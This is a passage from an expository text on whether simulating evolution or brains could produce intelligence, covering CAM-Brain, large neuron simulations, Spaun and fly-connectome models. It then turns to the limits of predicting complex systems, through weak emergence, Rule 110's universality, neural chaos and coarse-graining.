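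She also assumed that a second run of evolution would succeed. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the common argument that intelligence can't be extraordinarily difficult to produce because blind evolution produced it in humans. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. In a large enough universe it will still evolve somewhere, and whoever wonders about it will live on one of those rare planets. They will see that evolution succeeded in their own past, exactly as they would if intelligence evolved on every second planet. Our own existence may therefore be very weak evidence about the odds. How weak depends on how one should reason from the fact that one exists, which is disputed. Under some approaches, our existence does favour the view that intelligence evolves easily.

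If a simulation of Earth's whole history has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing intelligence, a programmer would need to run it a trillion times to expect one success. Based on Cotra's figure, that would take 10⁵³ FLOP in total.

Shulman and Bostrom found some evidence that avoids the problem. Octopuses and crows solve problems impressively, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. We would exist whether or not octopuses had become clever, so we were not bound to find clever octopuses. Their cleverness suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to an octopus's abilities without extraordinary luck. The first nervous systems may still have needed such luck to arise, and so may the step from clever animals to language and science, which only one lineage on Earth is known to have taken.

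## Does simulating more of a real brain produce more intelligence?

A builder who copies an existing brain doesn't have to repeat evolution. Proponents hope that a simulation with enough neurons, or enough biological detail in each one, will turn out to be intelligent even if nobody fully understands why. Researchers have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains without getting anything like intelligence. The models that do something recognizable are much smaller. People designed the functions of one, and others use wiring from a real insect.

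### A billion neurons by 2001

Hugo de Garis led the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. In the mid-1990s he expected to evolve artificial nervous systems of a thousand neurons within about a year, a million within five years and a billion by 2001. He called the project CAM-Brain, after the cellular automata machines it used, which are computers designed to update cellular automata quickly.

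The neurons occupied a three-dimensional grid of cells. The cells' update rule first grew branches that connected the neurons, then carried signals along the branches. A genetic algorithm varied the growth instructions and kept the circuits that did best at a chosen task. In his 1997 talk *ATR's BILLION NEURON ARTIFICIAL BRAIN PROJECT*, de Garis said that his group had already made circuits containing 10 million neurons and would meet its target on time.

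The group did get a fast machine. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara report in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* that it could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in roughly a second, growing and testing tens of thousands of circuits along the way. It updated 150 billion cells a second, 750 times as many as the machine de Garis had started with. But it could hold at most 32,000 modules, or 40 million neurons, 4% of the billion the project had aimed for. By 1999, de Garis was calling the billion neurons the project's "original aim" in *ATR's ARTIFICIAL BRAIN PROJECT*. He left ATR in 2000, and the target date passed without a billion-neuron brain. He had hoped an artificial brain would control a robot kitten, but the group does not appear to have published a demonstration of this.

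CAM-Brain's main difficulty, which more memory would not have removed, was that its builders had to design the brain themselves. At one second each, the machine could evolve 32,000 modules in about nine hours, but a person had to specify what each module should do and how the modules should connect. At ten minutes per module, that would take more than two and a half years of full-time work, even if the person already knew which 32,000 functions add up to a mind.

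### Simulations as large as a brain

Other researchers based the overall structure of their models on real brains. In October 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a model with 100 billion neurons. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, a web page that quotes his account, gives the running time as 50 days on 27 processors. The model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings of real brains, but its connections had no means of learning.

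At IBM, Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of a cat's cortex, on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which reviews earlier simulations, reports that this one ran about 643 times slower than real time for each hertz of average firing rate. If the neurons fired five times a second on average, one second of activity would take nearly an hour to simulate. Scientific American simplified the result in the full headline of *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011), which also credited IBM with simulating all of the cat brain.

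In November 2009, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, wrote an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer calling the company's claim of a cat-scale brain simulation a hoax. IBM's model treated each neuron as a single point with one voltage, much like the integrate-and-fire neuron. A real neuron has long branches that process signals before they reach the cell body, and many kinds of channel that let charged particles through its membrane. Markram thought a large enough computer could run billions of point neurons without getting any closer to simulating a cat's brain.

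Markram was right that matching a cat's number of neurons is not the same as simulating a cat, but he had no evidence that adding the missing biology would produce a cat's abilities. His own project's main result did not provide any, because it modelled cortical activity with no task to perform. In 2015 he and a large team published a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex, containing about 31,000 neurons in 55 shapes. The team could not measure most of the connections, so it predicted them from where the neurons' branches came close together. The simulated tissue switched between synchronized and unsynchronized activity as the researchers changed its calcium level, and it reproduced several findings from experiments on living tissue.

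In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, dividing each neuron into hundreds of compartments. GeekWire reported that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. The Allen Institute's visualization, in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, shows the cortex at rest.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Speed relative to real time | Behaviour shown |
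|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1 quadrillion | about 4.3 million times slower | brain-like rhythms, no task |
| IBM's cat-scale model, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | about 643 times slower per hertz of average firing rate | patterns of spikes, no task |
| Blue Brain's cortical column, 2015 | 31,000 | about 37 million | slower than real time | activity resembling that of living tissue, no task |
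| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | up to 32 times slower | resting activity, no task |

Izhikevich's model had about three million times as many neurons as Blue Brain's, and Blue Brain's neurons were far more detailed, but neither could perform any task that a psychologist would recognize. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that simulating more of a brain produces more intelligence, because the researchers were mostly testing computers or studying tissue and gave the simulations little opportunity to behave intelligently. Even a living mouse could do little without the features that the mouse model lacked. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the model could not rewire its connections, had no neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond) and received no detailed sensory input.

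These models also run too slowly to gather experience. A model running 32 times slower than real time would take 32 years to simulate the first year of an animal's life. Izhikevich's model would take more than four million years.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in a human brain, run on 11.2 million processor cores, so size is no longer the obstacle. Storing that many connections takes a lot of memory, so the program can instead regenerate each one from a fixed procedure when needed. But a connection that is always regenerated the same way can't record what the brain has learned, and a version that learned would have to store the changes. Feng and colleagues present the simulator as a tool for studying brain disorders and testing ideas about treatment, and don't claim that a brain of the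 right size will begin to think.

IBM's larger run in 2012 had also set realism aside. Engadget's *IBM supercomputer simulates 530 billion neurons and a whole lot of synapses* (2012) noted that IBM's abstract disclaimed any biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. The run had more than five times as many neurons as a person, so neuron count alone is a poor measure of realism.

### Spaun, a smaller model with something to do

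Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo started from the tasks they wanted a model to perform. Their model, Spaun, published in *Science* in 2012, had only 2.5 million spiking neurons. It received images of digits and symbols through a single simulated eye and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could perform eight tasks and switched between them when shown a symbol for the next one, without anyone altering the model.

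In Eliasmith's method, the designer specifies what a group of neurons should represent and compute, and software finds connection weights that make the neurons do approximately that. The software works like a compiler, which translates a programmer's instructions into a form that a processor can run.

For example, two neurons can represent a number *x* between −1 and 1. Suppose the first fires at 50 + 50*x* spikes a second and the second at 50 − 50*x*. When *x* is 0.4, they fire at 70 and 30, and the next group can recover the number with a weighted sum:

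*0.01 × 70 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.4*

If the designer wants the next group to receive 2*x*, the weights become 0.02 and −0.02, and the sum is 0.8. The software then multiplies these weights by each receiving neuron's sensitivity to the number to get the connection strength between each pair of neurons. Real neurons respond along curves and with some noise, so Spaun used large groups of simulated neurons, and the software chose the weights that minimized the average squared error. Weighted sums of many different response curves can also approximate functions such as *x*².

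Spaun encoded each concept, such as "four" or "first position", as a list of 512 numbers. To store the digits 4 and 7 in order, it combined "first position" with "four" and "second position" with "seven", then added the two results. It combined them using a kind of multiplication that produces another list of the same length. Reversing the multiplication with "first position" gave back a noisy version of "four", which a group of neurons matched to the closest stored digit. Other groups, modelled on the basal ganglia deep in the brain, selected which operation to perform next.

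The results were good for such a small model. Spaun recognized about 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. Given a list of digits to remember, it recalled the first and last better than those in the middle, as people do. After seeing 1, 11, 111 and then 4, 44, 444, it could also infer the pattern and continue 5, 55 with 555. In counting tasks, its answers took longer the further it had to count.

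Spaun therefore did far more than any model in the table, although only Blue Brain's had fewer neurons. But its abilities came from Eliasmith's group, who worked out how to perform each task before compiling the method into neurons. In one task, Spaun learned which of several choices was most likely to bring a reward, but it could not learn a new kind of task beyond its original eight. A programmer could run much the same equations without simulating neurons. The group simulated them to find out whether a brain could work this way, and Spaun's human-like errors and delays are evidence that it might.

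Spaun also took hours to simulate each second on the computers of 2012, so even a designed brain of modest size was far from practical.

### From a wiring diagram to a fly

Spaun's designers chose its functions. In a fruit fly, evolution has already chosen them, and biologists now have the wiring. A map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them is called a connectome. To make the first complete one for a fly's brain, researchers stained the brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the result, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

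Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned that map into a simulation of about 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons. For each pair of connected neurons, they counted the synapses from one to the other. Other researchers' software had predicted from the images which chemical messenger each neuron releases, and this determined whether its signals excite or inhibit. The weight was then

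*weight = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts*

All the neurons had the same threshold and timing. The researchers adjusted only one number, 0.275, and did not train the model.

A neuron in this model fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. A single spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses has a weight of 27.5 millivolts, but it raises the voltage by only about 4 millivolts because the signal fades within a few milliseconds and the voltage responds slowly. Two such spikes arriving together are enough to make the neuron fire.

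The researchers then activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in all 100 runs. When the researchers shuffled the weights at random, it fired in only one of 100. The result therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring, not just on its set of weights.

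They also tested the model's predictions on living flies. For each of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, they bred flies in which light would switch on only that type. The model predicted that switching on 11 of the types would make the flies lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* later reported that the model had predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The figure probably comes from this experiment, which tested one movement in real flies. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91%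 were correct. Without the 106 from this experiment, the figure was 84%.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had linked one class of taste neuron to an attraction to low levels of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong. Real flies behaved as predicted. In a separate circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies agreed. Anyone looking only at the direct connections would probably have expected both groups to do so. The model suggested that inhibitory neurons were cancelling the second group's signals.

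In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it. A real brain is never silent, so an inhibitory neuron can start a movement by quieting another neuron that was holding the movement back. The model can't reproduce this, which is probably why it missed a cell type called Phantom. It also underestimated a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on slower chemical signals that the model leaves out.

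### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Futurism reported that Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The company hoped to emulate a mouse next and eventually a human.

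Eon Systems' more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a combination of existing parts. The brain is Shiu's model with a separate model of the visual system attached, and the body is a published model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as contact with sugar into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and moves the body.

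Those few neurons set quantities such as forward speed and turning, and a separate controller, trained to imitate how flies walk, works out the leg movements. Real flies have more than 1,000 such outgoing neurons. Eon Systems uses only a few, and chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. It compares them to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict roughly what the car will do without simulating the engine. The company also calls the activity of the visual system somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does.

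Independent neuroscientists asked how much of the behaviour came from the fly's brain. Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington connected a simulation of a roundworm's roughly 300-neuron nervous system to a fly's body. They kept the worm's network fixed and trained a second network to translate its output into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, as saying that any random network connected to the body the way Eon's was might produce a walking fly.

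The obvious control is to shuffle the connectome and see whether the fly still behaves the same way. Shiu and colleagues had run this control for the proboscis in 2024, but Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge the embodied fly. Shiu told The Transmitter that the embodied fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

Janelia's newer map of a male fly may make the brain's contribution easier to test. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Soon after the map's release, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Mineault looked for the code behind these videos and found that most did not show a complete loop from sensing to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained on a single song, made little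 use of what it saw, and could not play other songs. Other projects added a trained program so flexible that the connectome hardly mattered.

In June 2026, *Nature* published another map, which joins the fly's brain to its nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that local circuits throughout the body work together to produce behaviour, which challenges the idea of central control. If so, a model that sends a few commands from the brain to a trained walking controller leaves out much of the system that moves the fly.

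### What the wiring leaves unknown

The four-unit memory described earlier shows that a wiring diagram alone does not determine what a network stores. Every unit connects to every other, so the diagram is the same whether the network stores (+1, −1, +1, −1) or (+1, +1, −1, −1). The memory is in the strengths of the connections. A connectome also gives the number of synapses between two neurons and often whether they excite or inhibit. But as Mineault points out, it does not give the exact strength of a synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side.

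Shiu and colleagues filled the gap by assuming that all synapses are equally strong and all neurons are alike. This worked surprisingly well, but a fly is a favourable case because fly brains vary little between individuals and their wiring determines much of what they do. Learning has a larger role in the cortex of a mammal. Two people with similar wiring may speak different languages, and a model that gave every synapse the same strength would probably miss this difference.

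The fly models also leave out chemistry and have no hunger, arousal or mating state. A hungry fly and a full one can have the same wiring diagram but respond differently to sugar. The norns in *Creatures* were more complete in this respect, since simulated chemicals changed what they did and what they learned, although Grand had invented both the chemicals and the brain.

A connectome also records a brain's connections at only one moment, and it does not include the rule by which they change. Hebb's rule is one candidate, but norns used a quite different rule, in which each connection had a short-term and a long-term weight. Two simulations of the same young brain could develop differently from identical experiences if their builders chose different rules.

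A builder who wants a human-like mind has two options. One is to copy an adult brain, which requires knowing the strengths of about 100 trillion synapses, because those strengths probably store most of what the person has learned. The other is to copy an infant's brain, which contains much less knowledge. The builder then needs the right learning rules, a body that can act on its surroundings, people to learn from, and a computer fast enough to simulate an entire childhood.

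Training can supply some of the missing values. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues published the model of the fly's visual system that Eon used. They took the connections for 64 cell types from the connectome, then trained 734 unknown values, such as the strengths of synapses between cell types, until the network could detect motion. The trained network then predicted how real neurons in the fly's visual system respond. Predicting neural responses is a much stricter test than making a virtual fly walk, because the worm's network could also make the fly walk. Applying the stricter test to a simulated human brain would require recordings of individual neurons on a scale that nobody can yet make.

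## Can anyone predict what such a system will do without running it?

Shiu and colleagues knew every weight in their fly model and the equation for every neuron, but they had to run it to find out that certain taste neurons would suppress feeding. Anyone who builds a much larger brain-like system will want to know in advance whether it will learn, get stuck or do damage. Four separate obstacles can prevent this:

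- There may be no shortcut, so that the only way to find the state after a million steps is to compute a million steps.
- Tiny differences in the starting state may grow until they change the outcome.
- The system may respond to surroundings that nobody can know in advance.
- People may not agree on how to describe the behaviour they want to predict, such as "intelligent" or "harmless".

A system can have any one of these problems without the others. For example, a thermostat follows a simple rule, but nobody can predict when it will switch on next March without knowing the weather.

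### Weak emergence and computational irreducibility

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) considers a system of small parts and a rule that updates them. He calls a large-scale property of the system weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule and the conditions acting on the system, "but only by simulation".

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three of them are. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five live cells, but it soon scatters live cells in all directions. Bedau asks whether it will grow for ever, and nobody knows how to answer that by studying the five cells. Running the pattern shows that it stops growing after 1,103 steps, with 116 live cells.

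Other patterns in the same world are easy to predict. A glider, which also has five live cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved one cell diagonally. If it hits nothing, after four million steps it will be a million cells away along that diagonal.

Bedau contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole has powers that the activity of its parts does not explain. He finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no sign that science needs it. Weak emergence avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection to the word "emergence", because the rule fully determines the result. But a designer can't use the concept to work out which rule will produce a mind.

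Philosophers disagree about whether weak emergence is a fact about the system or about our knowledge. Bedau intends it as a fact about the system, and says that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a definition based on what people can derive must be about knowledge. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the same term for large-scale facts that are unexpected given the low-level principles. The R pentomino's fate might stop being emergent by Chalmers's definition once everyone had got used to it, but it remains emergent by Bedau's unless there is a shortcut to predicting it, which nobody has ruled out.

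The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that there may often be no shortcut for predicting what a system will do. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without calculating the Moon's position at every second until then, because they have equations for its orbit. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Wolfram argued that such a shortcut requires a more sophisticated computation than the system performs. Some systems are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting state. No computer is more sophisticated than a universal system, so no general shortcut can exist for predicting one. Wolfram called this computational irreducibility.

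Wolfram also conjectured that irreducibility is common in nature. He acknowledged that the known ways of making physical systems act as universal computers were "arcane", and that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only in such systems.

### Rule 90 and Rule 110 from one live cell

Two simple cellular automata show the difference a shortcut for prediction makes. Each is a single row of cells that are on (1) or off (0). A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules.

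Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. Joyce and colleagues borrowed the table for their brain model from Rule 110. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, explains that under this rule a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same.

In the table, both rules start from one live cell, with 0s everywhere else. The table also shows Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two nearest numbers in the row above.

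| Step | Pascal's triangle | Rule 90 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 | 101 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 2 1 | 10001 | 111 |
| 3 | 1 3 3 1 | 1010101 | 1101 |
| 4 | 1 4 6 4 1 | 100000001 | 11111 |
| 5 | 1 5 10 10 5 1 | 10100000101 | 110001 |
| 6 | 1 6 15 20 15 6 1 | 1000100010001 | 1110011 |
| 7 | 1 7 21 35 35 21 7 1 | 101010101010101 | 11010111 |

You can get a row of Rule 90 from a row of Pascal's triangle by writing 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even one, then putting an extra 0 between neighbours. This works because the sum of two numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd, and Rule 90 makes a cell 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours was 1 in the previous row.

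The triangle makes it possible to skip ahead. Suppose someone wants the cell *d* places to the right of the start at step *t*. If *t* + *d* is odd, the cell is 0. Otherwise it depends on the number in position *k* of row *t* in Pascal's triangle, counting positions from zero, where

*k = (t + d)/2*

By an old result in number theory, that number is odd exactly when every power of two in the binary expansion of *k* also appears in that of *t*.

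For example, at step 1,000, the cell 40 places to the right has *k* = 520, which is 512 + 8. The number 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, which includes both, so the cell is 1. For the cell 42 places to the right, *k* is 521, or 512 + 8 + 1. The sum for 1,000 doesn't include 1, so the cell is 0. Running Rule 90 to step 1,000 would take about a million cell updates. Running it to step one million would take about a trillion, while the shortcut only compares two numbers of about 20 binary digits.

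Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 110, but some of its behaviour follows directly from the rule. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell on its right is a 1, and otherwise stays 0. The 0 just left of the pattern always meets this condition and the 0 just right of it never does, so the pattern grows by one cell to the left at every step and never grows to the right. After a million steps it will be 1,000,001 cells wide.

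The inside of the pattern is much harder to predict. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) describes small structures that move through a regular background and collide. Sometimes one passes through another with a slight delay, but a collision can also create a cascade of new structures, and the outcome may not be clear for a very large number of steps. In the run from one live cell, Wolfram found that the right-hand part of the pattern settled into a fairly simple repeating structure after 2,780 steps, though nothing in the first eight rows suggests that number.

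### What Cook proved

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 was universal. Matthew Cook proved it while working as his assistant and published the proof in 2004, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

Cook's proof uses the moving structures to imitate a very simple computer called a cyclic tag system, which has a tape of Ys and Ns and a list of strings. At each step, it deletes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was Y, it adds the current string to the end of the tape. Then it moves on to the next string in the list, returning to the first after the last.

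For example, suppose the list is YYY, N and the tape starts as Y. The system deletes the Y and adds YYY. It then deletes the first Y and adds N, leaving YYN. Next it deletes the first Y and adds YYY, leaving YNYYY. With a suitable list and tape, a cyclic tag system can carry out any computation. In Rule 110, groups of moving structures represent the symbols and the strings, and collisions between these groups delete and add symbols.

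Cook's later paper gives a method for turning any computer program into a starting row for Rule 110. A certain sequence of 14 bits eventually appears if the program stops, and never appears if it runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so no procedure can decide, for every starting row, whether those 14 bits will ever appear.

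This result is about the worst case, and many individual runs are easy to predict. A row of 0s stays all 0s under Rule 110. An ordinary personal computer is also universal if it has enough memory, but anyone can predict that its calculator program will show 42 for 17 + 25.

The starting rows in Cook's proof are also very unusual, with repeating patterns that extend forever to the left and right and exact spacing between the structures. Esolang's *Rule 110* notes that nobody knows whether the rule is universal when it starts from a finite pattern. Cook's proof therefore does not establish that the run from one live cell lacks a shortcut. Anyone can now predict the right-hand part of that run after step 2,780.

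Running the rule *t* times always gives the state after *t* steps, so the practical question is whether any method is much faster. The original proof left this open because its translation slowed programs down exponentially. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a translation with a much milder slowdown. Their result implies that a general method for jumping ahead as easily as in Rule 90 would contradict the widely held conjecture that some computations can't be sped up enormously by using many processors at once. But a method 10 or 100 times faster than running every step would be consistent with the conjecture.

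Simulated brains are also finite. Joyce and colleagues' 90-region model has 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) joint states. It must eventually repeat one, so it is always possible in principle to determine its long-run behavior. Wolfram made the same point about finite cellular automata, but added that the calculation presumably can't be quick for a universal rule. Irreducibility might therefore be a serious practical problem for a brain-like system, but nobody has shown that the questions people would ask about one are among the hard cases.

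### Chaos in networks of neurons

A shortcut is of little use if a small error in the starting state changes the answer. In Rule 90, flipping one starting cell changes 1,024 cells at step 1,023 but only two at step 1,024. The formula predicts every cell correctly only if the starting row is known exactly.

In *Chaos in Random Neural Networks* (1988), the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers showed when a network of simple neurons becomes this sensitive. Their model is equivalent to

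*dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)*

Here *xᵢ* is the total input to unit *i*, and time is measured in multiples of the neuron's time constant. The function *tanh* turns a unit's input into an output between −1 and 1. *tanh*(*x*) is close to *x* when *x* is small and levels off when *x* is large. The weights are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *g*/√*N* in a network of *N* units. Dividing by √*N* keeps the total input from growing with the size of the network.

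When activity is weak, the signals a unit receives are typically about *g* times as large as the activity of the units sending them, while the term −*xᵢ* makes the unit's own activity fade. If *g* is below 1, the fading is stronger than the incoming signals, and activity dies out from any starting state. If *g* is above 1, weak activity grows until *tanh* levels off. The network then stays active in an irregular pattern that never repeats, and two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially. The change at *g* = 1 is sharp only for an infinitely large network. A small one with *g* slightly above 1 may still settle into a steady state or a repeating cycle.

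When errors grow exponentially, measuring the starting state more accurately extends a prediction only slightly. If an error doubles every 10 milliseconds, one that starts at a billionth of the signal becomes as large as the signal in about 300 milliseconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only another 100 milliseconds.

To test how sensitive a real brain is to small changes, Michael London and colleagues made single neurons in the cortex of anaesthetized rats fire one extra spike (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, 2010). They detected a small rise in activity nearby, and estimated from their recordings that the extra spike led to about 28 more among the neurons that received it. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 at the next stage. Inhibition prevents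 this growth, but the extra spike would still soon change the exact pattern of spikes.

An animal can still recognize food and walk towards it. London and colleagues concluded that the brain can't rely much on the exact timing of ordinary spikes, because even one stray spike disturbs that timing. The brain probably relies mainly on firing rates, which average over many spikes. So their experiment is evidence that detailed neural activity is unpredictable, but it isn't evidence that behaviour is unpredictable.

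Chaos also matters less for a simulation than for a brain. A programmer can repeat a run exactly by using the same starting state, inputs, random numbers and arithmetic. Chaos is a more serious problem for whole brain emulation, because small errors in the scan would soon make the copy's neurons fire differently from the original's. The copy might still have the same memories and temperament, but no one could use it to predict the original's next thought.

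### Unknown surroundings and vague questions

Bedau's definition refers to both a system's rule and the conditions acting on it. For a system that interacts with the world, those conditions include everything that reaches it from outside. To predict a norn's adult habits, someone would have to know when its player would stroke or slap it. Learning makes prediction harder, because each event changes how the norn responds to later ones.

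*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* poses a puzzle about prediction. A designer chooses the starting cells in one corner of a very large grid and wants the whole grid to look like a giant smiley face after a given time. The cells outside the corner start at random, and the designer cannot see them. The rule is completely known and a computer can run it, but nobody can compute the grid's actual future without knowing those other cells.

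The designer could test a pattern in thousands of random surroundings and count how often it succeeds. A developer can test a brain-like system the same way and get a reasonable estimate if the real surroundings resemble those in the tests. The estimate is much less reliable for kinds of surroundings that nobody tried.

A prediction also needs a definite question. "Will these 14 bits appear?" is definite, and so is density classification, in which a computer can check whether all the regions are on. "Will this creature be curious?" becomes definite only once someone decides which patterns of activity count as curiosity. Similarly, Grand and colleagues could not have determined whether a norn's apparent unrequited love was real, even from a complete list of its future neuron states, without first deciding which patterns count as love.

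### What is predictable on a larger scale

Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few large-scale variables in place of the state of every unit. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tried it on all 256 of Wolfram's simplest rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, reduced each block to a simpler description, and looked for a new rule that would update the descriptions correctly. To qualify, the new rule had to give the same answer in either order:

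*run the old rule, then simplify = simplify, then run the new rule*

One success was Rule 146, whose patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. Three steps of Rule 146 then correspond to one step of Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1.

Suppose the row contains a solid run of 15 live cells that fills five blocks. Rule 128 predicts that the number of solid blocks will fall from five to three, then to one, then to zero, so the run will be gone after nine steps of Rule 146. Rule 128 does not describe the irregular pattern elsewhere in the row, which doesn't matter to someone interested only in solid blocks.

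Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether they failed on the other 16 for a fundamental reason or because they had too little computing power. The coarse-grained rule was sometimes as complicated as the original, so coarse-graining did not always make prediction easier.

Their best-known result, a coarse-graining of Rule 110 to Rule 0, is less impressive than it sounds. Rule 0 turns every cell to 0 in a single step. The coarse-graining works because Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, which can therefore appear only in the starting row. If a block of five cells counts as 1 only when it contains 01010, every block is 0 after that row. *Prediction* (2010) describes Rule 110 as becoming relatively simple and predictable from the right coarse-grained perspective, but this coarse-graining lets us predict only that one sequence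 will never reappear, and nothing about the collisions that make Rule 110 interesting. An irreducible system can therefore have predictable features, but they may not be the ones anyone wants to predict.

Models made of brain regions are also coarse-grained. But Joyce and colleagues did not derive their update rules from the behaviour of neurons, so there is no reason to expect that simulating billions of neurons and averaging them would give the same result as simulating the 90 regions.

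Averages are often predictable even when single events are not. *Prediction* gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature and pressure are easy to predict. Similarly, if each of 10,000 neurons has a 5% chance of firing in the next few milliseconds, and they fire independently, the total that fire will usually be between about 455 and 545, although nobody can say which ones. If the neurons all respond to a shared signal instead, their fluctuations no longer cancel and the total can vary far more.

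Sompolinsky and colleagues could also predict averages in their chaotic networks. They calculated, without simulating any particular network, how quickly a unit's activity typically stops resembling its earlier activity. But an average can leave out what matters most, such as which of its two memories the four-unit network has recalled.

A designer can also build in some predictability. A Hopfield network has an energy that can never rise, which guarantees that the network will come to rest but does not show which memory it will reach. Wolfram noted that in a spin glass, a closely related kind of disordered magnet, finding a state below a given energy is NP-complete, so no known method is reliably much faster than a huge search. It can therefore be very hard to predict where a system will settle, even when it is easy to prove that it will.

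### Loosemore's complex-systems argument

Richard Loosemore thought that the gap between parts and whole undermined the usual way of designing AI. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), a set of posts from a mailing list on advanced AI, he started from the Game of Life. Its rule is very short, but he believed that no set of equations would ever derive from it all the regular forms that appear in the game, such as the guns that fire gliders. He then argued that a general intelligence would have to contain the kinds of mechanism that usually lead to such behaviour. Its parts would adapt, affect one another and form new concepts from experience.

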